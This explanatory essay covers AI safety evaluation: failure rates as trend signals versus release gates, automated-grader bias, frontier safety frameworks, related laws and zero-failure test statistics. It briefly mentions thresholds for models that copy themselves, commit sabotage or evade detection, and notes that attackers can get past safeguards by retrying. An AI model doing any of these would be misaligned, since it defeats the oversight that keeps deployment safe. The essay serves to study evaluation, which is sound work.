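# Safety metrics as trend signals and as thresholds for deployment decisions

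## What is the difference between a metric that gates a release and one that tracks a trend?

A safety metric is a number that summarises how an AI model behaved when its developer tested it for harmful behaviour. The most common kind is a failure rate, which is the share of trials in which the model shows the harmful behaviour being tested, under a stated test procedure and scoring rule. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test prompts with a method of scoring the answers, and found that 79% rely mainly or only on such pass/fail proportions. Developers use these numbers both to track whether successive versions of a model are improving and to decide whether to release a version to the public, but a number that is good enough for tracking progress can still be a poor basis for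 a release decision.

Suppose an assistant sometimes gives dangerous medical advice. The old version failed on 0.8% of the test prompts, and the new version fails on 0.4%. This comparison is useful to a product team trying to make each version better than the last. If the prompts and grading stayed the same, and the gap is bigger than chance would produce, something in the latest round of training probably helped and the team should keep it. The team can conclude this without deciding whether 0.4% is low enough.

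The release committee needs an estimate of how much harm the model could do, and the fall from 0.8% does not provide one. The true failure rate could be 2%, with the grader missing most of the failures, or the failures that remain could be the lethal ones. The committee also does not know the model's exposure, meaning how often and with what access people will use it in situations where a failure could do harm.

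Exposure can matter more than the failure rate. Yu and colleagues work through a case in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo failed 0.6% of the copyright tests in the HarmBench benchmark. They suppose that a medium-sized platform gets 3.6 million queries a year and that about 1% are relevant attempts to get round the model's safeguards, so the model fails a little over 200 times. If 0.2% of those failures end in litigation, at about $31,600 each, the expected liability is roughly $10,000 a year. With the same failure rate but a million daily users, or much harsher damages, their estimate is 100 to 1,000 times higher. They acknowledge that these figures are rough guesses.

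### Gates, trend signals and the two ways to be wrong

A gate is a rule, set in advance by the developer, that allows a release, blocks it or attaches conditions to it depending on a measured result. The threshold is the level of a capability, risk or measured score that triggers the gate. A trend signal is a metric that people track to see how it changes over time or across model versions, with no release rule attached. In the example, 0.4% is a trend signal for the product team. It would be the input to a gate if the developer had said beforehand that any version above, say, 0.5% would be held back.

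A gate can let through a model that is actually over the limit, which is a false pass, or stop one that is actually within it, which is a false alarm. Manufacturers face the same two errors when they test products. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US standards agency, traces the practice to the testing of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to use, but without any testing, duds might have been discovered only in battle. Inspectors therefore fired a sample and accepted or rejected the whole lot. The purpose is to decide whether to accept that lot, and NIST distinguishes this from estimating the lot's quality and from quality control, which follows a production process over the long run. Engineering course notes from the University of Rhode Island use the traditional names for the errors. Accepting a bad lot is the consumer's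 risk, and rejecting a good one is the producer's risk. These names also fit AI, since a false alarm loses the developer money and a false pass mostly harms other people.

*Getting smarter with data* describes the same distinction in health services. An accreditation body checks whether a clinic has an adequate system for recalling patients, and either accredits the clinic or doesn't. An improvement programme working with the same clinic tracks how the rate of routine testing is changing.

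### Ability, tendency and safeguards

A failure rate of 0.4% can also refer to quite different things. It might mean that a model, with testers pushing it as hard as they can, writes a working cyberattack in 0.4% of attempts. That is a measurement of what the model can do. It might mean that the model lies to its user in 0.4% of ordinary conversations, which is a measurement of what it tends to do. Or it might mean that attackers get past the developer's filters in 0.4% of attempts, which is a measurement of how well the safeguards hold. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recognises part of this distinction when it defines safety evaluations as measuring "capabilities or behaviors". (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

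The distinction matters because each measurement can be misread in a different way. A low capability score may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary conversations is weak evidence of what the model will do for someone trying to misuse it. A safeguard that fails 0.4% of the time is weak against anyone who can keep trying, because if attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 250 is about 63%. None of the three figures can substitute for another. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still know how, and anyone who removes the refusal gets that knowledge.

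### Why a comparison can survive a biased test

Suppose that a test relates to the truth in the following simple way:

measured rate = constant bias + (scale × true rate) + noise

The bias is an amount that the test adds every time. The scale is how much the measured rate moves when the true rate moves. The noise is chance variation from one run to the next. Now subtract the old version's result from the new version's:

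new measured rate − old measured rate = scale × (new true rate − old true rate) + difference in noise

Subtracting one result from another removes the bias they share. As long as the scale is positive, the difference has the correct sign, apart from noise. But when a committee compares one result with a fixed limit, there is no second result to subtract, so the bias remains.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show where such a bias and scale can come from. Developers commonly have a second language model grade the answers of the first, and the grader makes mistakes. Call the share of real failures that it flags its sensitivity, and the share of harmless answers that it correctly passes its specificity. Then the measured failure rate will on average be

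(sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity).

Lee and colleagues write the formula for correct answers, but the same algebra applies to failures. The bias is the rate at which the grader flags harmless answers, and the scale shrinks as the grader gets worse. The table shows two hypothetical graders that both report a fall in the failure rate from 0.8% to 0.4%.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
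|---|---|---|
| Real failures flagged | 20% | 100% |
| Harmless answers flagged by mistake | 0% | 0.3% |
| True failure rate, old version | 4% | 0.5% |
| True failure rate, new version | 2% | 0.1% |
| Gate with a limit of 0.5% (the new version passes) | false pass | correct |
| Gate with a limit of 0.3% (the new version is stopped) | correct | false alarm |

With either grader, the product team correctly concludes that the new version is better. But the committee has a measured rate of 0.4%, and the true rate could be 2% or 0.1% depending on the grader. Even the team should be careful about the size of the improvement, because under grader B the true rate fell by four fifths while the measured rate halved.

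Grader A is realistic. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automated grader for AI agents that handle customers' transactions and found that it caught roughly a fifth of the known failure patterns. On one batch of conversations, the grader reported no failures. The usual correction, subtracting the bias and dividing by the scale, doesn't work when the reported rate is zero. Without independent human labels, a zero from such a grader puts no upper limit on the true failure rate.

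Random errors do not cancel when two results are compared. If each result has random error of a given size, the difference between them has random error about 1.4 times as large (the square root of two). Laboratory medicine accounts for this. To tell whether a patient is ill, a doctor compares a blood test with a fixed reference interval. To tell whether the patient is changing, the doctor compares the difference between two tests with the reference change value. The formula for this value in *The Future of Tumor Markers* contains the square root of two, the imprecision of the assay and the patient's natural variation, but no term for bias. An instrument that always reads a little high is acceptable for watching one patient over time, but it can still put a healthy person above the reference limit.

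The cancellation also depends on the test making the same errors on both versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives a case where it did not. Fiedler compared two openly available models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with an answer key. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but two automated graders put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points, and chance could not plausibly explain either gap. Both graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For one of them, the scale term was 0.09 on Gemma and 0.38 on Qwen. Correcting that grader's results as if it erred equally on both models put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points.

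Those models came from different developers, and two versions of one model are probably more alike. But retraining can change the length and tone of a model's answers, which may well affect a grader's scores. So tracking a trend requires the same prompts, procedure and grader each time, plus some check that the grader applies the same standard to the old and new versions.

### What a gate needs as well

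A metric that gates a release needs to correspond to real harm. Correcting the grader against human labels gives the committee the true failure rate on the test, but not the amount of harm users will suffer. Yu and colleagues point out that a fall in a toxicity score from 0.48 to 0.23 may not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because few developers of such scales have checked them against real-world outcomes. Such a score can still track a trend if lower scores do go with less harm, but a release threshold based on it would permit an unknown amount of harm.

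The developer also has to state how likely the gate is to pass a model that is over the limit and how likely it is to stop one that is within it. A product team that misreads a trend can usually correct the mistake in the next version, whereas a false pass releases an over-limit model to the public.

The developer also has to decide what action a result will trigger before the result comes in. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that companies have strong incentives to find a risk acceptable in hindsight, and that setting criteria in advance removes some of the room for this. They concede that the same incentives may instead lead companies to produce lower risk estimates in the first place. This seems right, and it is a reason to be careful about who does the measuring, but hardly a reason to leave the limit open until the result is known.

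A comparison between models can sometimes gate a release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "relative capability assessments", in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already evaluated. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology tests, the developer may infer that it poses less biological risk. A bias that shifts both models' scores equally does not affect this comparison. But the result supports a release only if the developer had good grounds for thinking the older model acceptable, and if people will use the new one in much the same way.

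### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) distinguishes three main quantities that a threshold could limit. They differ in how easily a developer can measure them and how closely they track harm.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model gets extra scrutiny or obligations. The EU's AI Act, for instance, applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But it is a loose proxy for danger, since better methods produce capable models with less computation, and some large models are harmless. The Forum recommends using it at most as a first filter for deciding which models to examine more closely, and Koessler and colleagues agree.

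A capability threshold describes an ability that, once a model has it, calls for stronger safeguards. The Forum's example is a model that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Capabilities are more closely related to harm than compute is, and easier to test than risk. The Forum reports that developers use this type of threshold most, but it leaves out context, such as who will have access to the model and how well society can defend itself.

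A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such limits for decades. Koessler and colleagues cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and below one in a million it is broadly acceptable. Risk thresholds are the type that addresses what the release committee wants to know, but AI developers have neither the accident records nor the well-understood failure modes that make the aviation number usable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds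 when they decide.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risk below those thresholds (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). By March 2025, twelve companies had published such policies, nine of them with capability thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models.

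## How do frontier safety frameworks say measurements will decide a release?

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have one, and each framework contains thresholds. Most of these thresholds describe something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and hardly any are test scores. Staff test the model to find out whether it has the capability, and then senior people decide how to respond.

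| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the threshold | Description of an ability or a use | Description of an ability, at two levels | Description of an ability, with a lower tier for some risks |
| Role of test scores | Evidence in an argued case | Preset scores suggest that a model may have reached a level | Warning points sit just below each level |
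| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A corporate governance body (2025 edition) |
| What follows | A case for the model's safety, with delay promised only in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release, and during development at the higher level | Stronger security and safeguards, in proportion to the harm |

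### Anthropic: from named tests to an argued case

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more than the others. Under the first version, from September 2023, if tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, Anthropic would not deploy it or train it further until the matching safeguards were in place. Anthropic named the tests in advance and set numbers for running them, such as a new round every three months and a sixfold buffer meant to leave room for a model to improve before it reached the threshold.

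A year later the company reviewed how well it had followed these rules. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with ones it considered better. It also had not designed the tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict a buffer with any confidence. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, which is probably right. The delay matters little, but staff could notice it only because the rule specified a number. The buffer was a worse problem, because Anthropic couldn't enforce a number it had no way of measuring.

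Version 2, in October 2024, dropped the tests fixed in advance. Anthropic argued that such tests could miss new risks or trigger well below the level of real concern, and that its best tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. Instead, the company had to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. This arguably made the policy stricter, because inconclusive results could no longer clear a model. But version 2 loosened the rule on autonomy. Under version 1, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. Version 2 made this ability a "checkpoint" that led only to more testing and faster preparation.

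Version 3, a complete rewrite from February 2026, changed what happens after a model crosses a threshold. The edition in effect since July has four thresholds. The first is a model that can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The second, for novel weapons, is a model that can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. The third concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to commit serious sabotage. The fourth concerns the automation of research, where Anthropic also looks at the pace of AI progress.

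It takes an argument from test scores, trials and expert opinion to show that a model replaces a world-leading weapons specialist, because no single test can show this. Anthropic accepts this and says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. It therefore asks for a "strong argument", for example that small groups of users will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. People disagree about whether such judgment is a good replacement for fixed rules.

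Even the strong argument is a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for two of the four thresholds, known chemical or biological weapons and sabotage, but does not promise to follow any of the recommendations regardless of what other developers do. It reasons that if one careful company paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. Anthropic does promise to delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it cannot yet make the strong argument and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong safety argument and Anthropic's own protections fall short of theirs. So under version 3 a test result blocks nothing by itself, although Anthropic says it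 would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the case is good enough. They do this mainly through Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. A public release that is significantly more capable than earlier models needs a separate analysis. If the case depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose much the same risk anyway, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors, must also approve it.

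Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. That makes independent checking important, but the policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. An outside firm also checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

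### OpenAI: preset scores and a final judgment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stays closer to the if-then design. It sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical capability creates a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

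Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen beforehand to suggest that the model may have reached a capability level. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has not reached the level and recommend no further action. Otherwise, it can decide that the model has reached the level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group then reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leadership, which makes the final decision, overseen by a Board committee.

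The preset scores are therefore part of the procedure, but the outcome also depends on "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written for Californian and European rules, explains that low scores on some evaluations can help rule out a capability, but high scores don't show that the model has it. These evaluations test something easier than the dangerous task itself. A model that can't answer questions about failed laboratory procedures is unlikely to be able to coach a novice through making a weapon, but a model that answers them all may still be unable to do so.

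This reasoning works only if the testers got the best performance the model can give. OpenAI tries to ensure this by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the most capable settings and the best available tools. It still regards any one-time result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. A low score, which lets a model through without a deep dive, may therefore understate what the model can do. OpenAI's answer is to watch for better techniques and retest as needed, but by the time it does, the model may already be public.

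Each level has fairly definite consequences. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. Under the framework, OpenAI must halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. This requirement became relevant in 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a new model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) then confirmed that the model was at that level.

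OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Like Anthropic's, OpenAI's standard for release can depend partly on what its competitors do.

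### Google: warning points and a lower tier

Google's framework is built around critical capability levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes the five levels in the April 2026 edition, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and two degrees of speeding up AI research. A model reaches the higher AI research level if it could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

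Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level. A model that reaches this threshold may reach the critical level in the foreseeable future, possibly before the next scheduled assessment. Suppose Google assesses a model in January and June, and the model's ability grows steadily. If the critical level were the only threshold, the model could pass in January, cross the line in March and go unnoticed until June. An alert in January would give staff time to prepare safeguards or test sooner. How much time they have depends on how fast the model improves, so a margin that is large enough one year may be too small the next.

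The 2026 edition also adds tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The tracked level for weapons involves the same low- to medium-resourced attackers as the critical one, but less damage. The other covers stealth and situational awareness, meaning roughly a model's ability to avoid detection and to understand its own circumstances. Tracked levels are more than trend signals because Google attaches safeguards to them in proportion to the harm, though these are milder than the safeguards for critical levels.

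The same edition recommends stronger security for models that reach the critical levels for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, to protect them from theft by insiders and non-state groups. Google's February 2025 edition required a corporate governance body to approve a safety case before a model at a critical level became generally available. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

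All three companies define at least some of their thresholds against a fixed baseline in the past. Google measures how much a model helps an attacker compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's biology threshold uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic suggests using the best AI models of 2023 for novel weapons. A fixed baseline matters because small increases in danger add up against it and eventually cross the threshold. If a company compared each model only with its predecessor, ten such increases could all pass.

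### Deciding tests and informational tests in one document

Developers publish a system card with a model to report its safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, and its headings separate the two uses of a measurement. The biology section has one group of tests for assessing the High level, another for the Critical level, and a third called "additional informational assessments". The cybersecurity and self-improvement sections also have an informational group.

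The headings also show which levels were in question. Cybersecurity has a heading for Critical but not High, presumably because OpenAI had already rated an earlier Astra model Critical, while self-improvement has one for High but not Critical. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached High in self-improvement.

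The *Preparedness Framework* gives an example of a test relevant to a model's level. OpenAI tests whether a model can supply critical and sensitive information at each of five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, including how to fix problems in the laboratory. The stages are based on an account of how an attack would happen, so a poor score at a necessary stage is a reason to think the model would not help a novice much.

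By contrast, the card calls two tests "internal, exploratory", in passages quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). In Bio-Probe, a model reads a hypothesis and the background to a biology experiment, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. OpenAI built the test from 21 unpublished results contributed by seven academics. In EUREKA-Bench, a model tries to invent new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. Each method receives separate grades for accuracy and novelty.

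OpenAI could use both tests to track whether its models are getting better at scientific work. But it is hard to say what score on either would show that a release is unsafe. A model that predicts experiments well might speed up vaccine research or weapons research. Also, 21 results are few to base a decision on. Before using Bio-Probe to decide releases, OpenAI would have to work out how a model's skill at choosing hypotheses relates to the danger it poses.

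Google organises its reports in a similar way. The biology and weapons part of the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has an assessment against the critical level (about five pages), another against the tracked level, and then a section of "additional static evaluations" (about one page).

Even a test in a deciding group does not determine the outcome by itself. OpenAI's cybersecurity heading accurately describes the evaluations as "used to inform the assessment" of the Critical level. If a score is above an indicative threshold, the leadership could still decide, after a deep dive, that the model is below the level. The headings do show which results OpenAI considered relevant to the decision, which makes the decision easier to criticise.

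### What a numeric limit promises

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has used actual pass marks. Its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set two numeric limits for deployment. On restricted requests, such as for help with biological or chemical weapons, the system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20. On MASK, a public honesty benchmark, its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2.

A limit like this is much easier to check than a description, because nobody needs to interpret terms like "meaningful help" or "strong argument". When the benchmark is public, as MASK is, outsiders can repeat the measurement.

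But the limit on restricted requests is a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because it applies only to a particular set of prompts, scored in a particular way. A safeguard that lets through nearly 5% of restricted requests is also weak against anyone who keeps trying. Fourteen independent attempts give a better than even chance of an answer, and an attacker who finds a phrasing that works every time will do much better.

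The limit also applies to how often safeguards fail, not to how capable the model is. If a weak model answers 4% of restricted requests, its answers may contain nothing that isn't already in a library, but a much stronger model with the same rate might provide a workable design for a weapon. Both would pass, so a fixed limit permits more harm as models improve. The other companies' descriptive thresholds avoid this problem because they require stronger safeguards for more capable models.

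The honesty limit of 1 in 2 applies to results on MASK, which uses neutral questions to establish what a model takes to be true. The test then puts the model in a situation with a reason to lie, such as writing publicity for a company, and measures how often its statements contradict its earlier answers. A rate of 45% therefore does not mean that the model lies in 45% of ordinary conversations. Even so, 1 in 2 is a lenient limit for a test of lying under pressure. A model whose dishonesty rate rose from 10% to 45% between versions would still pass, although anyone watching the trend would want to know what had gone wrong in training.

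### What the law asks for

The laws let developers choose the thresholds. In Europe, companies can voluntarily follow the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, published in July 2025, signatories must define tiers of increasing danger for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. If tiers don't suit a risk, a company may define other acceptance criteria. It must explain how it uses the tiers or criteria to judge whether a risk is acceptable, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. However, the Code does not set a failure rate or test score that a model must meet.

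OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* responds to these requirements by committing the company not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further safeguards bring the risk down. OpenAI calls the framework's three tiers for cyberattacks "measurable thresholds", but they consist of descriptions and examples, without scores. The framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI relies mostly on finding these problems after release, arguing that monitoring then deals with many of the risks better than testing beforehand. Google has an exploratory critical level for manipulation, a capability threshold that a model could cross before release.

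California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to identify whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how the developer considers the results and its safeguards when deciding whether to deploy. The developer chooses the thresholds. The numbers in the law instead determine which companies and models it covers, based on revenue and training compute, and how large a disaster counts as catastrophic, which is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

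New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, likewise requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks. They must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Neither the revenue figure nor the deadline sets a test score that a model must reach before release.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a catastrophe as starting at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, while its *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the legal definition, which starts at more than 50 deaths. This much lower bar for harm did not change the capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The second and third tiers in the *Frontier Governance Framework* repeat the *Preparedness Framework*'s High and Critical definitions almost word for word. OpenAI may have good reasons for this, since a model that helps a novice make a known weapon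 could cause a disaster of either size.

SB 53 also makes the wording of a framework matter more, because a developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine. A regulator could fairly easily show that a company had broken a promise to keep a measured rate below 1 in 20, but it would be much harder to show that an argument was too weak or a holistic judgment was wrong. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to prefer descriptions to numbers. The binding document is not always the best-known one. OpenAI names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, and Anthropic handles the law's requirements in a compliance document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

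## How many clean tests does it take to rule out a rare, severe failure?

Suppose a developer sends a model 520 dangerous requests and it refuses them all. The measured failure rate is zero, but a model that answers one such request in 1,000 would also refuse all 520 more often than not. Passing every test can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in N tries, a developer needs about 3N tests without a failure. That is 300 tests if the limit is one failure in 100, and three million if it is one in a million.

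### The rule of three

Let p be the true failure rate, and assume that every test is a separate chance to fail at that rate. The model passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence, is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

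(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 520 clean tests, the exact formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.57%, or 1 in 174. At any higher rate, 520 tests would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death or complication, and credits the formula to the statistician Hanley. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, regulators also require it for side effects that no trial patient had.

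If the failure rate is at most 0.57%, a model that receives a million relevant requests a day could fail up to 5,700 times daily. Relevant requests are the kind the test covers, and they are usually a small share of the total. Using a collection of real chatbot conversations, Yu and colleagues estimated that about 1 query in 2,000 concerns self-harm. At that rate, a service would need two billion queries a day to receive a million about self-harm. A service with 20 million queries a day would receive 10,000 and fail on at most 57 of them.

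By the same rule, a developer needs about three clean tests for every expected use to show that a model will fail less than once, on average, over all those uses. If the model receives a million relevant requests a day, showing this for a year of use would take about 1.1 billion clean tests.

The ceiling is the worst case that the test allows, not an estimate of the failure rate. The 520 clean tests are also compatible with a model that never fails, and the drug-safety review notes that the rule can overstate the frequency of an unseen side effect. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a 2002 article in *The American Statistician*, warns that upper bounds chosen out of caution may backfire when people use them in later calculations. A company that hired enough staff to handle 5,700 failures a day would be planning for the worst case rather than the most likely one.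 The ceiling is still the right number for a gate, because the committee wants to know whether the model could be over the limit.

### When the test finds a failure, or covers many harms

If the test finds failures, the developer needs more trials to support the same claim. *CORE-RL* (2026) gives figures for a simulated robot. Showing with 90% confidence that its failure rate is below 5% takes 45 trials if there are no failures, 77 if there is one, 105 if there are two, and 306 if there are ten.

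The developer has to choose the number of trials beforehand. Suppose the developer runs 45 trials, sees one failure, and extends the test to 77, hoping to see no more. This gives the model a second chance to pass. A model that fails exactly 5% of the time would pass the original 45-trial test about 10% of the time, but about 14.5% of the time if the developer extends the test whenever there is one failure.

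The rule of three also applies to only one kind of failure, named in advance. If a developer tests for 20 kinds of harm and calculates a 95% ceiling for each, every ceiling has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If these errors are independent, the chance that at least one ceiling is too low can be as high as 64%. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the developer can allow each only a 0.25% chance of error, which takes about twice as many clean tests per harm. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities* (2026) makes the same point about failures that nobody has yet seen, where a guarantee has to allow for how many kinds there might be. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding up the 20 separate ceilings makes the total more pessimistic than intended, because the pessimism in each one accumulates.

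### How often an unsafe model comes out clean

If a clean test is enough for release, a model whose true failure rate p is over the limit still has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing. Kaur (2026) calculates how often such a model would pass in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The column for 520 prompts matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur reviews.

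| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a model's true failure rate is 1 in 100, 299 prompts are enough to bring the chance of a clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight test sets are at least that large. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, the model has a 59.4% chance of a clean result on AdvBench. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts, which is more than any of the eight sets contains.

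Requiring a longer clean run also produces false alarms. If the limit is one failure in 1,000 prompts, a model that fails once in 10,000 is well within it. But that model would fail at least once in about a quarter of 3,000-prompt tests, and a rule that allows no failures would then block it.

### The same problem in aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before anyone tested chatbots. The usual target for software that keeps an aircraft flying is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a flight of one to ten hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to check this by running the software. At one in a billion for a ten-hour flight, the average time to a failure is about ten billion hours,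 or over 1.1 million years with one copy running. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and testers could rarely afford the equipment to run more than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean run. They assume that the observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is then

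t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. So after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance of a failure in the next 1,000, and even odds of a billion clean hours require observing a billion clean hours first. By the same reasoning, the 520 clean prompts leave an even chance of a failure within the next 520 relevant requests, which would arrive in about 45 seconds at a million relevant requests a day.

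An observer who already had good reasons to trust the software would be more optimistic, but Littlewood and Strigini show that this confidence would come almost entirely from those earlier reasons, not from the tests. After 1,000 hours of clean testing, someone can give the software even odds of running a million hours without failure only if they essentially believed that at the start.

Fixing each failure as it turns up makes software better, but ruling out rare failures still takes a very long run of tests. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system whose developers fixed failures this way. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In data they cite on some large systems,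 about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain confidence in the fix is another long run without failures. This risk is probably greater for AI models, because retraining a model to remove one failure can change its behaviour on unrelated requests.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that extremely high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

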